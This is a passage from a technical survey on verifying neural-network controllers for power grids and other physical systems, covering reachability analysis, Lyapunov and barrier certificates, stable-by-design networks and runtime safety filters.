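*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) extends this to neural controllers. At each grid point, the method uses alpha-beta-CROWN to bound the commands the network could give for any reading within the allowed error. It then computes V as if an adversary picked the worst command in that range. The result is more pessimistic than necessary, because some of those commands may not correspond to any reading. But covering a range of readings helps with the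 gaps between grid points. For example, an allowed error of 0.1% would bring the spike into the range of commands at x = 2.0.

They tested this on a simulated rover that steers around obstacles, with three state variables and a five-second horizon. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and solving for V took about 20 seconds. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 random trajectories from every grid point with the rover's original, non-neural controller. The simulations missed many of the unsafe starting states that the Hamilton-Jacobi method found.

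Lin and colleagues compared their unsafe region with that of NNV 2.0, a popular tool that propagates sets, on a simpler version of the task. NNV's region was 1.9 times as large for a horizon of half a second and 3.2 times as large for 2.5 seconds, and they attribute the growth to the wrapping effect. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. With three state variables, their grid method is the better choice.

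The allowed error has to be justified, for example by measuring errors on test data. In another example, an aircraft follows the centre of a runway using a network that estimates its position from camera images. The proof succeeded when the error limits covered up to 99.68% of the errors in a test set of images, and failed at 99.7%. An operator would still need to know how often larger errors occur and whether they tend to come one after another, as they might in fog.

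### What current tools can do

The best comparison of tools for verifying closed loops is the annual ARCH-COMP event. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks, none of which is an energy system. The table shows how long a proof took for some of the benchmarks, with the number of state variables and the period covered.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
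|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6 variables, 5 s) | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training (4, 6 s) | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training (4, 6 s) | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller (4, 1 s) | unknown | 67 s | 825 s |
| Quadrotor (12, 5 s) | 33 s | 3,466 s | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking (4, 40 s) | unknown | no result | unknown |

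CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, and CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with the linear bounds of alpha-beta-CROWN. No tool is best on every problem. To prove the quadrotor claim, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, while CORA didn't split it at all. JuliaReach could only prove the claim for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume.

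The number of steps seems to matter as much as the number of variables. In one benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, issuing a new command every 0.02 seconds. The problem has only four state variables but takes 500 steps, compared with 50 steps for the quadrotor. CORA proved the claim only when each variable's starting range was cut to 40% of its original width, which left under 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent commands make the enclosures looser. An inverter that updates every few milliseconds would pose the same problem.

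Training can greatly reduce verification time. The two navigation controllers have the same size and task, but the designers trained the robust one on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA's time fell from 412 seconds to 2.3 seconds. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) takes a similar approach by including reachable-set computations in the training loss. This approach is the closed-loop counterpart of training dispatch networks with their certified bounds.

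Small modelling choices can also change whether a controller passes verification. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as updating its command continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each command until the next sample. With continuous updates, a controller for a single pendulum violates its specification, although the other three tools proved that it meets the specification when commands are held. Both results are correct for the models used, but only one can describe the real device.

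All of these controllers have at most 1,000 units and 12 inputs, making them far smaller than the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The set of solved problems was essentially the same as in 2025. JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14, but the docking benchmark remained unsolved. Even a reported proof depends on the software being correct, and Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* that nobody has formally verified a zonotope reachability tool.

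### Reachability studies of energy systems

Work on energy systems is less advanced. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) studies learned frequency control in a grid with four generation areas. Each area has four state variables (rotor angle, frequency, mechanical power and steam valve position), 16 in total. The neural networks have two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step.

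They enclosed the states for three one-second steps after a sudden load change in every area. The starting set was tiny, with a frequency deviation of at most 10⁻⁷ in the model's units. They plotted the enclosures around simulated trajectories but did not check them against a frequency limit. Three seconds is also short compared with the 10 to 60 seconds over which governors act and the minutes that central dispatch takes.

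The paper's main contribution is a faster method. Each area depends directly only on its neighbours, so the method computes a separate enclosure for each area instead of one for the whole grid. For a similar problem, a line of five cars with 15 state variables in total, the paper reports that computing one enclosure for all the cars took 11.4 hours, while computing separate enclosures took 21 seconds and gave the same bounds.

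In studies of microgrids, which are small local grids with their own generation, the neural network isn't always the controller. In *Neuro-Reachability of Networked Microgrids*, Zhou and Zhang (2021) used one to model a microgrid whose equations were unknown, while conventional controllers ran all four microgrids in the test system. The generators' output could vary by 20%, and some cases included a brief short circuit. The enclosures of the system's possible states were narrower and settled sooner with a second layer of control than with simple proportional control.

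To allow for errors in the learned model, Zhou and Zhang add an error term just large enough for the enclosures to contain every recorded trajectory. This is sensible, but a new disturbance could produce a larger error than any in the recordings, so the guarantee depends partly on which trajectories were recorded.

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) considers a local system that has storage and may lose its connection to the main grid. It works backward to find the starting states from which the storage can stay within its limits until the connection returns. A safe sequence of commands exists from each of these states, but a learned policy might not choose it.

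Buildings are easier to verify because their temperatures change slowly. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a list of if-then rules, and checks which temperatures the building can reach within a set number of steps. Part of that check gives only a probability. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) found that a small neural thermostat leaves the heater on for some inputs between 22 and 23 °C, where it should turn the heater off. That check covers a single command, so it doesn't show how hot the room would get.

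### Can a proof cover all future time?

Every result so far covers only a fixed number of steps. Over unlimited time, reachability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every closed loop whether it ever reaches a given set of states. Gates and colleagues note that this is true even for discrete-time linear systems.

It is possible to see why for ReLU controllers. Extend the one-bus plant to several variables, so that xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − uₜ for each of them. If F is any function that a ReLU network can compute, the policy u = x − F(x) gives

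xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ)

so the closed loop can follow any rule that a ReLU network can represent. Such a rule can store and edit data. A list of bits b₁, b₂, … fits into a single number:

s = (2b₁ + 1)/4 + (2b₂ + 1)/16 + (2b₃ + 1)/64 + …

For the list 1, 0 this gives s = 0.8125. Two ReLUs read the first bit:

b₁ = ReLU(4s − 2) − ReLU(4s − 3)

Removing that bit gives 4s − 2b₁ − 1, and adding a new bit b at the front gives (s + 2b + 1)/4. Two such lists can serve as a computer's memory, so a suitable network can carry out any program, one instruction per step. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a certain set then means deciding whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

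This result rules out a method that works for every controller, but an engineer only needs a proof for one. The construction is also unusually fragile because it needs unlimited precision. The standard 64-bit number format holds about 26 of the construction's bits, and even a small disturbance on a real grid would corrupt most of them.

A finite computation can sometimes prove that the voltage will stay within a given range forever. In the one-bus example with a disturbance of up to 0.1%, linear bounds prove that every state between −1% and 1% moves to between −0.85% and 0.85% in one step. The new range lies inside the old one, so the same bounds apply at every later step, and the voltage never leaves the original range. Engineers call a set with this property invariant. Interval arithmetic can't prove that this range is invariant, because its enclosure after one step is wider than the starting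 range.

*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) claims that, under a learned controller that heats and cools eight zones, temperatures never leave the comfort band of 20 to 26 °C once inside it, with a margin of 2.003 °C. The state has 84 variables. Yet in a simulated year under the same policy, at least one zone was outside the band 15.4% of the time. Both results could be true only if the building started outside the band and took 56 days to enter it.

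The likely explanation is how they estimated the quantities in the proof. They computed a proper upper bound on the slope of the network, but for the building they used the steepest slope in the recorded data, and the true slope may be steeper. They also measured how well the data covers the possible states by the distance from each recorded point to its nearest neighbour. Two tight clusters far apart would score well on that measure, even though the data has no points between them.

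## Can stability be proved without following every trajectory?

Reachability analysis follows the closed loop step by step, so the computation and the overestimate of reachable states can both grow with time. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published another approach in 1892. It uses a condition on a single step to prove asymptotic stability, which means that states that start near the target stay near it however long the system runs and eventually settle there.

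### The Lyapunov conditions

Let x* be the target state, such as nominal voltage, and let g be the closed loop, so that xₜ₊₁ = g(xₜ). A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state. Li and colleagues state the two conditions it has to meet:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V(g(x)) < V(x) at every state other than x*.

The usual analogy is energy. A pendulum with friction keeps losing energy until it hangs still, so we can tell without tracing its swings that it will stop.

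The second condition describes only one step, but it holds at every state, so it applies again after each step and V keeps falling. V also can't level off above zero if V and g are continuous and the trajectory stays in a closed, bounded set. For any small ball around the target, the drop V(x) − V(g(x)) then has a positive minimum m outside the ball. A trajectory that starts at V = c can therefore be outside the ball for at most c/m steps in total, so it eventually stays inside, however small the ball is.

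For the one-bus example with u = 0.5x, take V(x) = x². The next deviation is 0.5x, so

V(0.5x) = 0.25x² = V(x)/4

and V falls to a quarter at each step. From a deviation of 5%, it goes from 25 to 6.25 to 1.56 and on towards zero. This one line covers all future time, whereas interval arithmetic lost track of the same loop within four steps.

Suppose the policy is u = 2.5x. The command has the right sign everywhere, since it lowers a high voltage and raises a low one. But the next deviation is x − 2.5x = −1.5x, so its size grows by half at each step. Starting from 1%, the deviation goes to −1.5, 2.25, −3.4 and 5.1%, which exceeds the 5% limit on the fourth step. V grows by a factor of 2.25 each time.

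When V rises, the fault may also lie in the choice of V. Consider a system with two variables:

xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 2yₜ

yₜ₊₁ = 0.5yₜ

The system is stable, because y halves at every step and x then shrinks to zero. Yet V = x² + y² rises from 1 to 4.25 on the first step from (0, 1). The function V = x² + 10y² falls from 10 to 6.5 on the same step, and some algebra shows that it falls from every other nonzero state. For linear systems, engineers can calculate a suitable V directly. No general method exists for nonlinear systems, so researchers began training neural networks to serve as V.

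### Training a network to be the Lyapunov function

Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, train one network as the policy and another as V, in a loop:

1. **Propose.** Subtract each network's output at the target, so that both are exactly zero there. Train V to resemble a simple bowl, a multiple of the squared distance from the target, as a starting point.
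2. **Search for counterexamples.** Look for states where V is not positive enough or does not fall fast enough, using gradient steps and other search methods.
3. **Retrain.** Add those states to the training data and adjust both networks together. Repeat the search until it finds nothing.
4. **Verify.** Cut the region into boxes and bound both conditions over each box. If a box fails, sample new counterexamples around it and return to step 3.

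Only the last step can prove anything, because the others check individual points. Under the policy with the spike, V = x² rises from about 4 to 121 at x = 2.01. Verification therefore fails on the box that contains that point, which shows where to retrain.

V and its change are both zero at the target, so interval bounds on any box around it include zero, and the solver can't prove a strict inequality there. Hu and colleagues therefore cut out a small ball around the target and treat it separately. Inside the ball, they approximate the closed loop by a linear system, find a quadratic V for it, and check that the curvature they left out is too weak to reverse the decrease in V. However, they estimate the curvature by its largest value over many sampled points. The true maximum could be higher, so this part of the certificate is not a strict proof. Computing an upper bound on the curvature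 would fix this.

Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance instead. In their example, the verifier has to prove

V(g(x)) < 0.9 V(x) + 0.000001

Applying this repeatedly shows that V falls to about 0.00001, not that it reaches zero. With V = x² in the one-bus example, the remaining deviation would be about 0.003%, which is negligible for a voltage.

Both checks need equations for the plant. Hu and colleagues estimate theirs from recorded states, commands and rates of change. The engineer must list the terms that could appear in the equations, such as products and sines, and the data determine their coefficients. The guarantee still holds if the list includes unnecessary terms, but not if it omits a necessary one. If the measurements contain errors of known size, V must fall for every set of coefficients that fits the data. This method suits grids fairly well, because engineers often know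 the form of the equations better than their coefficients.

### Why the proof covers only part of the region

Suppose a verifier has checked the two-variable example on the box where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, using V = x² + 10y². The state (0.9, 0.9) is inside the box, and one step lowers V from 8.9 to 7.1. But that step leads to (2.25, 0.45), outside the box, where the verifier has proved nothing.

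The remedy is a level set, which contains all states with V at or below some value c. If the level set fits inside the box, a trajectory that starts in the set can't leave it, because leaving would require V to rise. In continuous time, it is enough to check that V exceeds c along the edge of the box. In discrete time, a state can jump over the edge, so the software also has to check where each step lands.

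The largest level set that fits in this box has c = 1. This ellipse covers about a quarter of the box and is the certified region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system provably returns to its target. The true region of attraction is the entire plane, so a starting state outside a certified region may still be safe.

A stable trajectory that starts inside the region can still break a limit on its way back. From (0, 0.3), x rises to 0.6 on the first step before it decays, so it would break a limit of 0.5.

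### Neural Lyapunov functions for power grids

In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Power System Transient Stability* (2022), Zhao, Wang and colleagues applied a loop of this kind to grids recovering from large disturbances. Their network for V is convex, so it has a single lowest point, and an extra term in the training loss rewards a larger region of attraction. The table shows how the work grew with the size of the system.

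| Test system | Initial samples | Samples added after failed checks | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 300 | 234 | 12.5 s |
| 3-bus | 300 | 634 | 31.5 s |
| 13-bus | 500 | 1,083 | 315 s |
| 39-bus | 1,000 | 4,668 | 1,264 s |
| 123-bus | 2,000 | 9,668 | 2,764 s |

On the 39-bus grid, Zhao and colleagues lowered the generators' inertia until some trajectories became unstable. Learned controllers on nine of the ten generators brought the simulated trajectories back to the target. For two of these generators, they also plotted the estimated region of attraction, which was clearly larger than the one from LQR, a standard method based on a linear approximation.

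It is less clear what the solver proved about the grid as a whole. Nine generators, each with an angle and a speed, give 18 state variables, and halving each variable's range once would produce 262,144 boxes. The published plots show V as a function of one generator's angle and speed. If the solver checked each generator separately, the proof would also have to account for disturbances from its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues call their method model-free, but that can apply only to the training, because the solver needs the grid equations to calculate how V changes.

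Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, looked for a function that would work on many grids. They studied the grid's own response to a fault, without a learned controller. They started from a standard energy formula, which adds the kinetic energy of the generators to the potential energy stored across the lines. They then added corrections from nine small neural networks, one for each type of bus, line or pair of buses. They used the same nine networks for every grid, so a larger grid only adds more terms to the sum.

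The training set began with 200 small grids of 6 to 15 buses and 50 medium grids of 50 to 99 buses. A solver formally checked the conditions on the small grids, apart from a small tolerance near equilibrium. The medium grids were too large for formal checking, so Han and colleagues tested sampled states instead. They then validated the function on 50 new small grids and 100 grids with at least 200 buses, using 100 million samples for each large grid.

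Han and colleagues argue that proofs on enough small grids and tests on enough medium ones make validity on the medium grids almost certain. Their training record is a reason for caution, because three times a function that had passed every check on the training grids failed on new ones, and they had to add more layouts. The final function passed, but 100 million samples are fewer than the corners of a 27-dimensional box, and their model of a 200-bus grid has at least 199 state variables.

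The function seems useful. On a 5-bus grid, it gave a larger region of attraction than the standard energy formula did. In some cross-sections, the region was close to that of a neural Lyapunov function built for that grid alone.

A second experiment shows that a learned stability test can transfer badly. Han and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a microgrid's settings would keep it stable after small disturbances. When they applied the test learned on a 4-bus microgrid to a 123-bus one, only 7% of the settings it accepted were stable. The test learned on the 123-bus microgrid made no such errors in samples of 40,000 settings on any of the three microgrids they tried. It also passed in 40 of 42 cases where they removed one bus, though all of these results come from sampling.

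### Barrier functions and contraction

Other properties can also be proved using a condition on a single step. A barrier function B proves that the system never enters a forbidden set. B must be zero or less at every allowed starting state and positive at every state in the forbidden set, and no step may take B from zero or less to a positive value.

In the one-bus example, B(x) = |x| − 5 is a barrier function for the 5% limit. With u = 0.5x and a disturbance w, the next deviation is at most 2.5 + |w|, so the voltage stays within the limit for any disturbance up to 2.5% per step. A barrier function doesn't show that the voltage returns to nominal. For example, u = 0 passes the same test without a disturbance, because the voltage never moves.

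Contraction is the property that any two trajectories move closer together. Under u = 0.5x, the gap between two voltages halves at every step, wherever they start. Contraction is useful when the target moves, because every trajectory converges to the planned one. Li and colleagues explain that switching the verifier from a Lyapunov condition to another property usually means changing only a few lines of code.

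Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller together with a learned measure of distance. In that measure, the gap between two trajectories must shrink at least as fast as

gap at time t ≤ e^(−0.1t) × initial gap

One method puts the certified bounds directly into the training loss, so that a loss of zero is a proof. For a ten-state drone, an obvious way to verify the condition would have meant checking more than 10³⁰ matrices, but a result from matrix theory reduced this to 1,024. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

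The learned distance can differ from ordinary distance by a factor of up to about seven, so the ordinary distance between two trajectories could grow by that factor before it shrinks. The proof applies only while the trajectories and the shortest path between them stay in the certified region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues did not prove that they do. Some simulated trajectories left the region and came back. The method also did not limit the size of the commands, which would matter for an inverter with a fixed rating.

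### Stability from the shape of the network

Another approach is to restrict the network so that every possible set of weights gives a stable loop. For the one-bus example, let r be the ratio of command to deviation, u/x. The next deviation is (1 − r)x, so

V(xₜ₊₁) = (1 − r)² V(xₜ)

V falls whenever the ratio r is strictly between 0 and 2, so any continuous policy that keeps r in this range is stable, however it was trained. The policy u = 2.5x is outside the range, and so is the policy with the spike, whose ratio is about −4.5 at x = 2.01. The rule also excludes u = −0.1x, which fitted the expert's records perfectly in the earlier imitation example.

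An engineer can build the rule into the network:

u = 2x · s(N(x))

Here N is any ordinary network and s is a smooth function whose output is always between 0 and 1. Training can then change the weights freely without making the loop unstable.

Continuity matters because without it the ratio u/x could shrink to zero while the deviation x does not. Suppose u = 0.5(x − 1) for x above 1 and u = 0.5x elsewhere. The ratio stays between 0 and 2, but a deviation that starts at 2 goes to 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125, and never gets below 1.

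The rule extends to a feeder with several inverters, each responding only to the voltage at its own bus. In the linearised model,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − X u

where x and u are now lists with one entry per inverter, and the matrix X describes how much each inverter affects each voltage. X is symmetric and positive definite in the standard model of a feeder without loops. Let λ be its largest eigenvalue, let kᵢ be the ratio at inverter i, and take V(x) = xᵀX⁻¹x, which is x² when there is one bus and X = 1. Multiplying out gives

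V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) ≤ −Σ kᵢ (2 − λkᵢ) xᵢ²

so V falls if every ratio is strictly between 0 and 2/λ. The inverters don't have to communicate, but the limit depends on the whole feeder. If ten similar inverters sit at nearly the same point, λ is about 10 and each ratio must stay below 0.2. A ratio of 0.5, which is safe for one inverter, would give a combined command of 5x and make the deviation four times larger at each step.

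### Frequency controllers that are stable by design

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, did this for inverters that help to stabilise grid frequency. The standard controller is linear droop, the proportional rule that governors also follow. An inverter can follow almost any curve, so a learned one might do better. Their plant model is the swing equation, which gives the frequency deviation ωᵢ at each bus:

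Mᵢ dωᵢ/dt = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σ Bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

M is the inertia, p the net power injected, D the natural damping from generators and loads, and u the amount by which the inverter reduces its power. The last term is the power flowing to neighbouring buses, which depends on the differences between the voltage angles θ.

Their V is essentially the kinetic energy of the generators plus the potential energy of the lines. They proved that V falls if every inverter's response uᵢ increases with ωᵢ and is zero at nominal frequency. This holds for any inertia, any positive damping and any layout of lines.

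The network's structure guarantees this. For positive deviations, it is a sum of ReLUs that switch on one after another as the frequency rises. The slope of each straight piece is the sum of the weights of the units already on. Training adjusts these slopes directly and keeps them non-negative, so the curve can't turn downwards. With enough units, the network can approximate as closely as desired any increasing curve that passes through zero and has a bounded slope.

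Cui and colleagues tested the design on a 39-bus model of the New England grid with ten generators and 30% of the power coming from inverters. The objective to minimise combined the largest frequency deviation with the amount of control used. Over a range of random load changes, its value was about 12.6% higher with the best linear droop than with the learned controller. In one test with a sudden load increase of 3 pu, both had a similar maximum frequency deviation, but the learned controller used much less power.

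A network trained without the shape restriction also reached a steady training loss, but in simulation it caused very large oscillations in the grid. Each training trajectory lasted just two seconds, so a slowly growing oscillation could have added little to the loss.

The proof assumes a simplified grid with lossless lines, constant voltages, basic generator models and inverters that respond instantly. The simulations used more detailed models of the generators and inverters, which is encouraging but doesn't extend the proof to those models.

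Cui and colleagues also overstate the region of attraction. They claim convergence from every state in which the angles of connected buses differ by less than 90 degrees, whatever the frequencies. V falls throughout that set, but the set isn't a level set of V. If two generators start at very different speeds, the angle between them can swing past 90 degrees while V is still falling, just as the state left its box in the two-variable example. The argument proves convergence only from level sets of V that fit inside the 90-degree region. These may still cover most ordinary disturbances, but engineers would have to calculate them for each grid and operating point.

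The swing equation also assumes that the inverter adjusts its power continuously. In continuous time, a steep response can't overshoot, so the slope has no upper limit. A real device updates in steps of length Δt. For a single isolated bus with a linear response of slope k, the frequency then follows

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − (Δt/M)(D + k) ωₜ

and stability requires (Δt/M)(D + k) to be less than 2, as in the one-bus voltage example. With the 0.01-second steps used in training, k can be almost 200 times M, which leaves plenty of room. Slower updates or lower inertia would leave less.

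### When the rule is stricter than necessary

An increasing curve is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Alduaij, Weng and Li, in *Beyond Monotonic Droop*, relaxed the rule in 2025 by counting the damping that generators already provide. They require only that

uᵢ(ωᵢ) + α Dᵢωᵢ

increases with frequency, for some α between 0 and 1. The inverter's own curve may then slope downwards, as long as the damping at the same bus outweighs it. For example, when frequency is slightly high, a solar inverter can keep its output up or even raise it while the generator cuts back.

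On the same 39-bus grid, the relaxed design reduced the loss of renewable output by 15% on average for load drops of up to 0.25 pu, compared with the increasing design. The largest reduction was 50%. After a load change of 1 pu, both designs had a maximum frequency deviation of about 0.09 Hz. After a drop of 0.1 pu, the deviation was larger with the relaxed design, at about 0.04 Hz compared with 0.03 Hz, but still small.

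This freedom increases dependence on the generators. If a generator disconnects, its damping disappears and the inverter's downward slope may no longer be safe. A smaller α leaves more margin, and Alduaij and colleagues suggest choosing it according to how uncertain the generator model is. The original rule doesn't require the engineer to know the damping.

### Choosing between the two routes

For a grid operator, guarantees by design have a clear advantage over a separately verified Lyapunov function V because they need no solver and apply to any grid that fits the model, whatever its size.

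## What can be checked while the controller is running?

A runtime check works with any policy because it tests one command in the current state before the equipment carries it out. A network that is stable by design must have a particular form, which many useful policies don't have.

Checking each command while the controller is running is much easier than proving every command acceptable in advance, because the state and the command are known numbers and only the disturbance before the next measurement is uncertain. For example, the policy with the spike between x = 2.00 and x = 2.02 passed all 101 tests, but at x = 2.01 the network outputs u = −8.995. One subtraction shows that the deviation would jump to about 11%, so the check rejects the command. The amount of computation the check needs doesn't depend on the size of the network. But accepting one command does not guarantee that an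 acceptable command will exist at the next step.

For the rest of this section, the one-bus example has a limit of 5% in either direction and a disturbance w of up to 1% per step:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − uₜ + wₜ

### Checking a dispatch against the grid equations

The simplest case is a network that computes generator settings. With the power network of Giraud and colleagues, a check could run as follows:

1. The network turns the present loads into generator settings.
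2. A power-flow solver computes the resulting voltages and currents. If it converges, power balances at every bus.
3. Software compares each quantity with its limit.
4. If every limit holds, the settings go to the generators. If not, a conventional AC-OPF solver computes new ones.

The power-flow solver was an obstacle to a proof in advance, but it can be used at run time because it only has to handle the current loads. To check that the dispatch would withstand a line outage, an operator has to repeat steps 2 and 3 for each outage on the list.

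If the fallback in step 4 takes 24 seconds, as Ipopt did on the 2,000-bus grid, it is fast enough for a dispatch that changes every five minutes but not for an inverter. Keeping the previous settings is quicker, but those settings must also pass the check because the loads have changed since.

### Switching to a simple trusted controller

The Simplex design pairs an unverified controller with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. A decision module forwards the unverified controller's commands as long as the simple one could still take over safely after the next step.

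Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, used it to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target. The trusted controller was a standard droop controller. Their barrier function h is positive only where droop control can keep the voltage safe. Every 3.2 milliseconds:

1. The neural network proposes a command.
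2. The decision module predicts h one step ahead from its present value and rates of change, then subtracts the largest possible prediction error.
3. If the result is zero or less, or the state could leave the range where the error bound holds, the droop controller takes over.
4. Otherwise, the inverter carries out the network's command.

The proof is by induction. If droop control can take over now, and every accepted command leads to a state where it still can, then it can always take over. The proof as written has a small gap, because it uses the predicted value of h at the end of the step as a bound for the whole step. h could briefly dip below that value during the step, though this is unlikely to matter over 3.2 milliseconds.

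In the one-bus example, the trusted controller is u = 0.5x, with commands capped at 1.5. At x = 4.5 the network proposes 0.2, so the next deviation could be 4.5 − 0.2 + 1 = 5.3. The decision module therefore switches to the trusted controller, which commands 1.5 and keeps the next deviation to at most 4.0.

Damare and colleagues tested the switch on a detailed microgrid simulator with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the switch activated after 127.4 steps, and without it the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2. In 100 ordinary runs per configuration, the neural controller never triggered the switch. A deliberate search from 100,000 starting states found five to eight inputs per configuration that led to violations with the neural controller alone, but none of these inputs did so with the switch in place.

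The trusted controller is usually slower, which is why engineers want the network. With only the solar inverter connected, droop control took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 for the network. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), in the traditional design the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over. Their version can switch back to the network and retrain it on its mistakes. Damare and colleagues' design switches back once h looks likely to stay positive for several steps, so that control doesn't flip back and forth.

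*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that needs no proof of the backup. It checks the backup's commands at run time too, so even the backup can be a neural network.

### Making the smallest safe correction

Switching from 0.2 to 1.5 is a bigger change than the limit requires. A safety filter looks for the safe command closest to the proposed one. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this as an optimisation problem, which for the one-bus example is

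minimise (u − u_proposed)²

subject to −5 ≤ x − u + w ≤ 5 for every w from −1 to 1

The worst disturbances are 1 and −1, so the constraint reduces to

x − 4 ≤ u ≤ x + 4

At x = 4.5 the command must be at least 0.5, so the filter raises it from 0.2 to 0.5. The next deviation is then at most 4.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 5.0.

The filter enforces the limit but does not make the controller good. At x = 2.01, the spike policy commands −8.995, and the filter replaces this with −1.99, the closest safe command. The new command still pushes the voltage the wrong way, and a bad disturbance would take it to 5%.

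### When no filter can hold the limits

Suppose the inverter can deliver commands of up to 1.5 in either direction. The filter never needs a command larger than 1. At the upper limit of 5, a command of −1 offsets the largest disturbance of +1, so the state stays at 5. From every state within the limits, some available command keeps the next state within them, whatever the disturbance. The same is true at each later step, so the filter can keep the state within the limits forever.

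The range from −5 to 5 is then *control invariant*, meaning that at every state in the range, some command keeps the system inside it. The filter has to find that command. Control invariance is a weaker condition than ordinary invariance, which requires that a particular closed loop never leaves the set.

If the command is capped at 0.5, the filter still raises 0.2 to 0.5 at x = 4.5, and its one-step check still passes. But the deviation may then be 5.0, and even the best available command can leave it at 5 − 0.5 + 1 = 5.5 after the next step. Intervening earlier only delays the problem, because the disturbance can add 1 at every step while the inverter removes at most 0.5. Even from nominal voltage, the deviation can reach 5.5% after 11 steps. No part of the range is control invariant, so no filter can guarantee the limits. The operator needs a larger inverter, support from other equipment,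 or a smaller disturbance.

*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) defines the safe set as the states that meet the limits now, and the feasible set as the states from which a policy keeps meeting them. With the lower cap and the worst disturbances, the safe set runs from −5 to 5, but the feasible set is empty.

In many systems, only part of the safe set is control invariant, and the filter has to keep the state inside that part. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can approximate the largest such part, but only for systems with few state variables. A barrier function is usually easier to obtain but describes a smaller part. Schoellig and colleagues note that the filter itself runs quickly once either one is available.

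### Keeping a safe fallback plan

A predictive filter avoids computing a large invariant set in advance. It looks for a complete plan at every step:

1. Take the present state and the proposed command.
2. Search for a sequence of commands that meets every limit over the next T steps and ends in a small set where a simple controller is known to be safe.
3. Among all such sequences, choose the one whose first command is closest to the proposed one.
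4. Apply only that first command, then measure the new state and start again.

To see why planning helps, suppose the inverter can deliver up to 1.5 but can change its command by only 0.5 per step. The deviation is 3.5, the last command was 0, and the policy proposes −0.5. The next deviation would be at most 3.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 5.0, so the proposal passes a one-step check. But the command can then rise only to 0 on the following step, so the deviation could reach 6.0.

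A predictive filter finds no safe plan that starts with −0.5, so it changes the command to 0. The plan is then 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, with worst-case deviations of 4.5, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.0. If the disturbance turns out smaller than the worst case, the filter accounts for that in the next plan.

If the solver finds no new plan, the filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) keeps following the last safe plan towards the final safe set. This works if that plan allowed for everything that has happened since. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that small departures from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. Solving it steers the system back to states where safe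 plans exist.

In the original one-bus example with a cap of 1.5, suppose an unusually large disturbance takes the deviation to 5.6%. A safe command would have to be at least 1.6, so the strict problem has no solution. The relaxed problem gives a command of 1.5. If the disturbance then stays within 1%, the deviation is at most 5.1% after one step and 4.6% after two.

The search for a safe plan is a fairly easy optimisation problem if the plant model and limits are linear. With the AC equations it is nonconvex, so a solver may miss a safe plan or run out of time. Model predictive shielding takes less computation because it simulates one fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such filters often judge a command by whether the backup manoeuvre would work. They may therefore override a policy that would have stayed safe by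 a different route.

### A shield for grid operation

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a simple shield on Grid2Op, a simulator in which a controller keeps a transmission grid running by changing line connections or generator output. The controllers tested could only disconnect a single line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates one step ahead. If any line would carry more than 98% of its rating, the shield blocks the action and, according to the appendix, does nothing instead.

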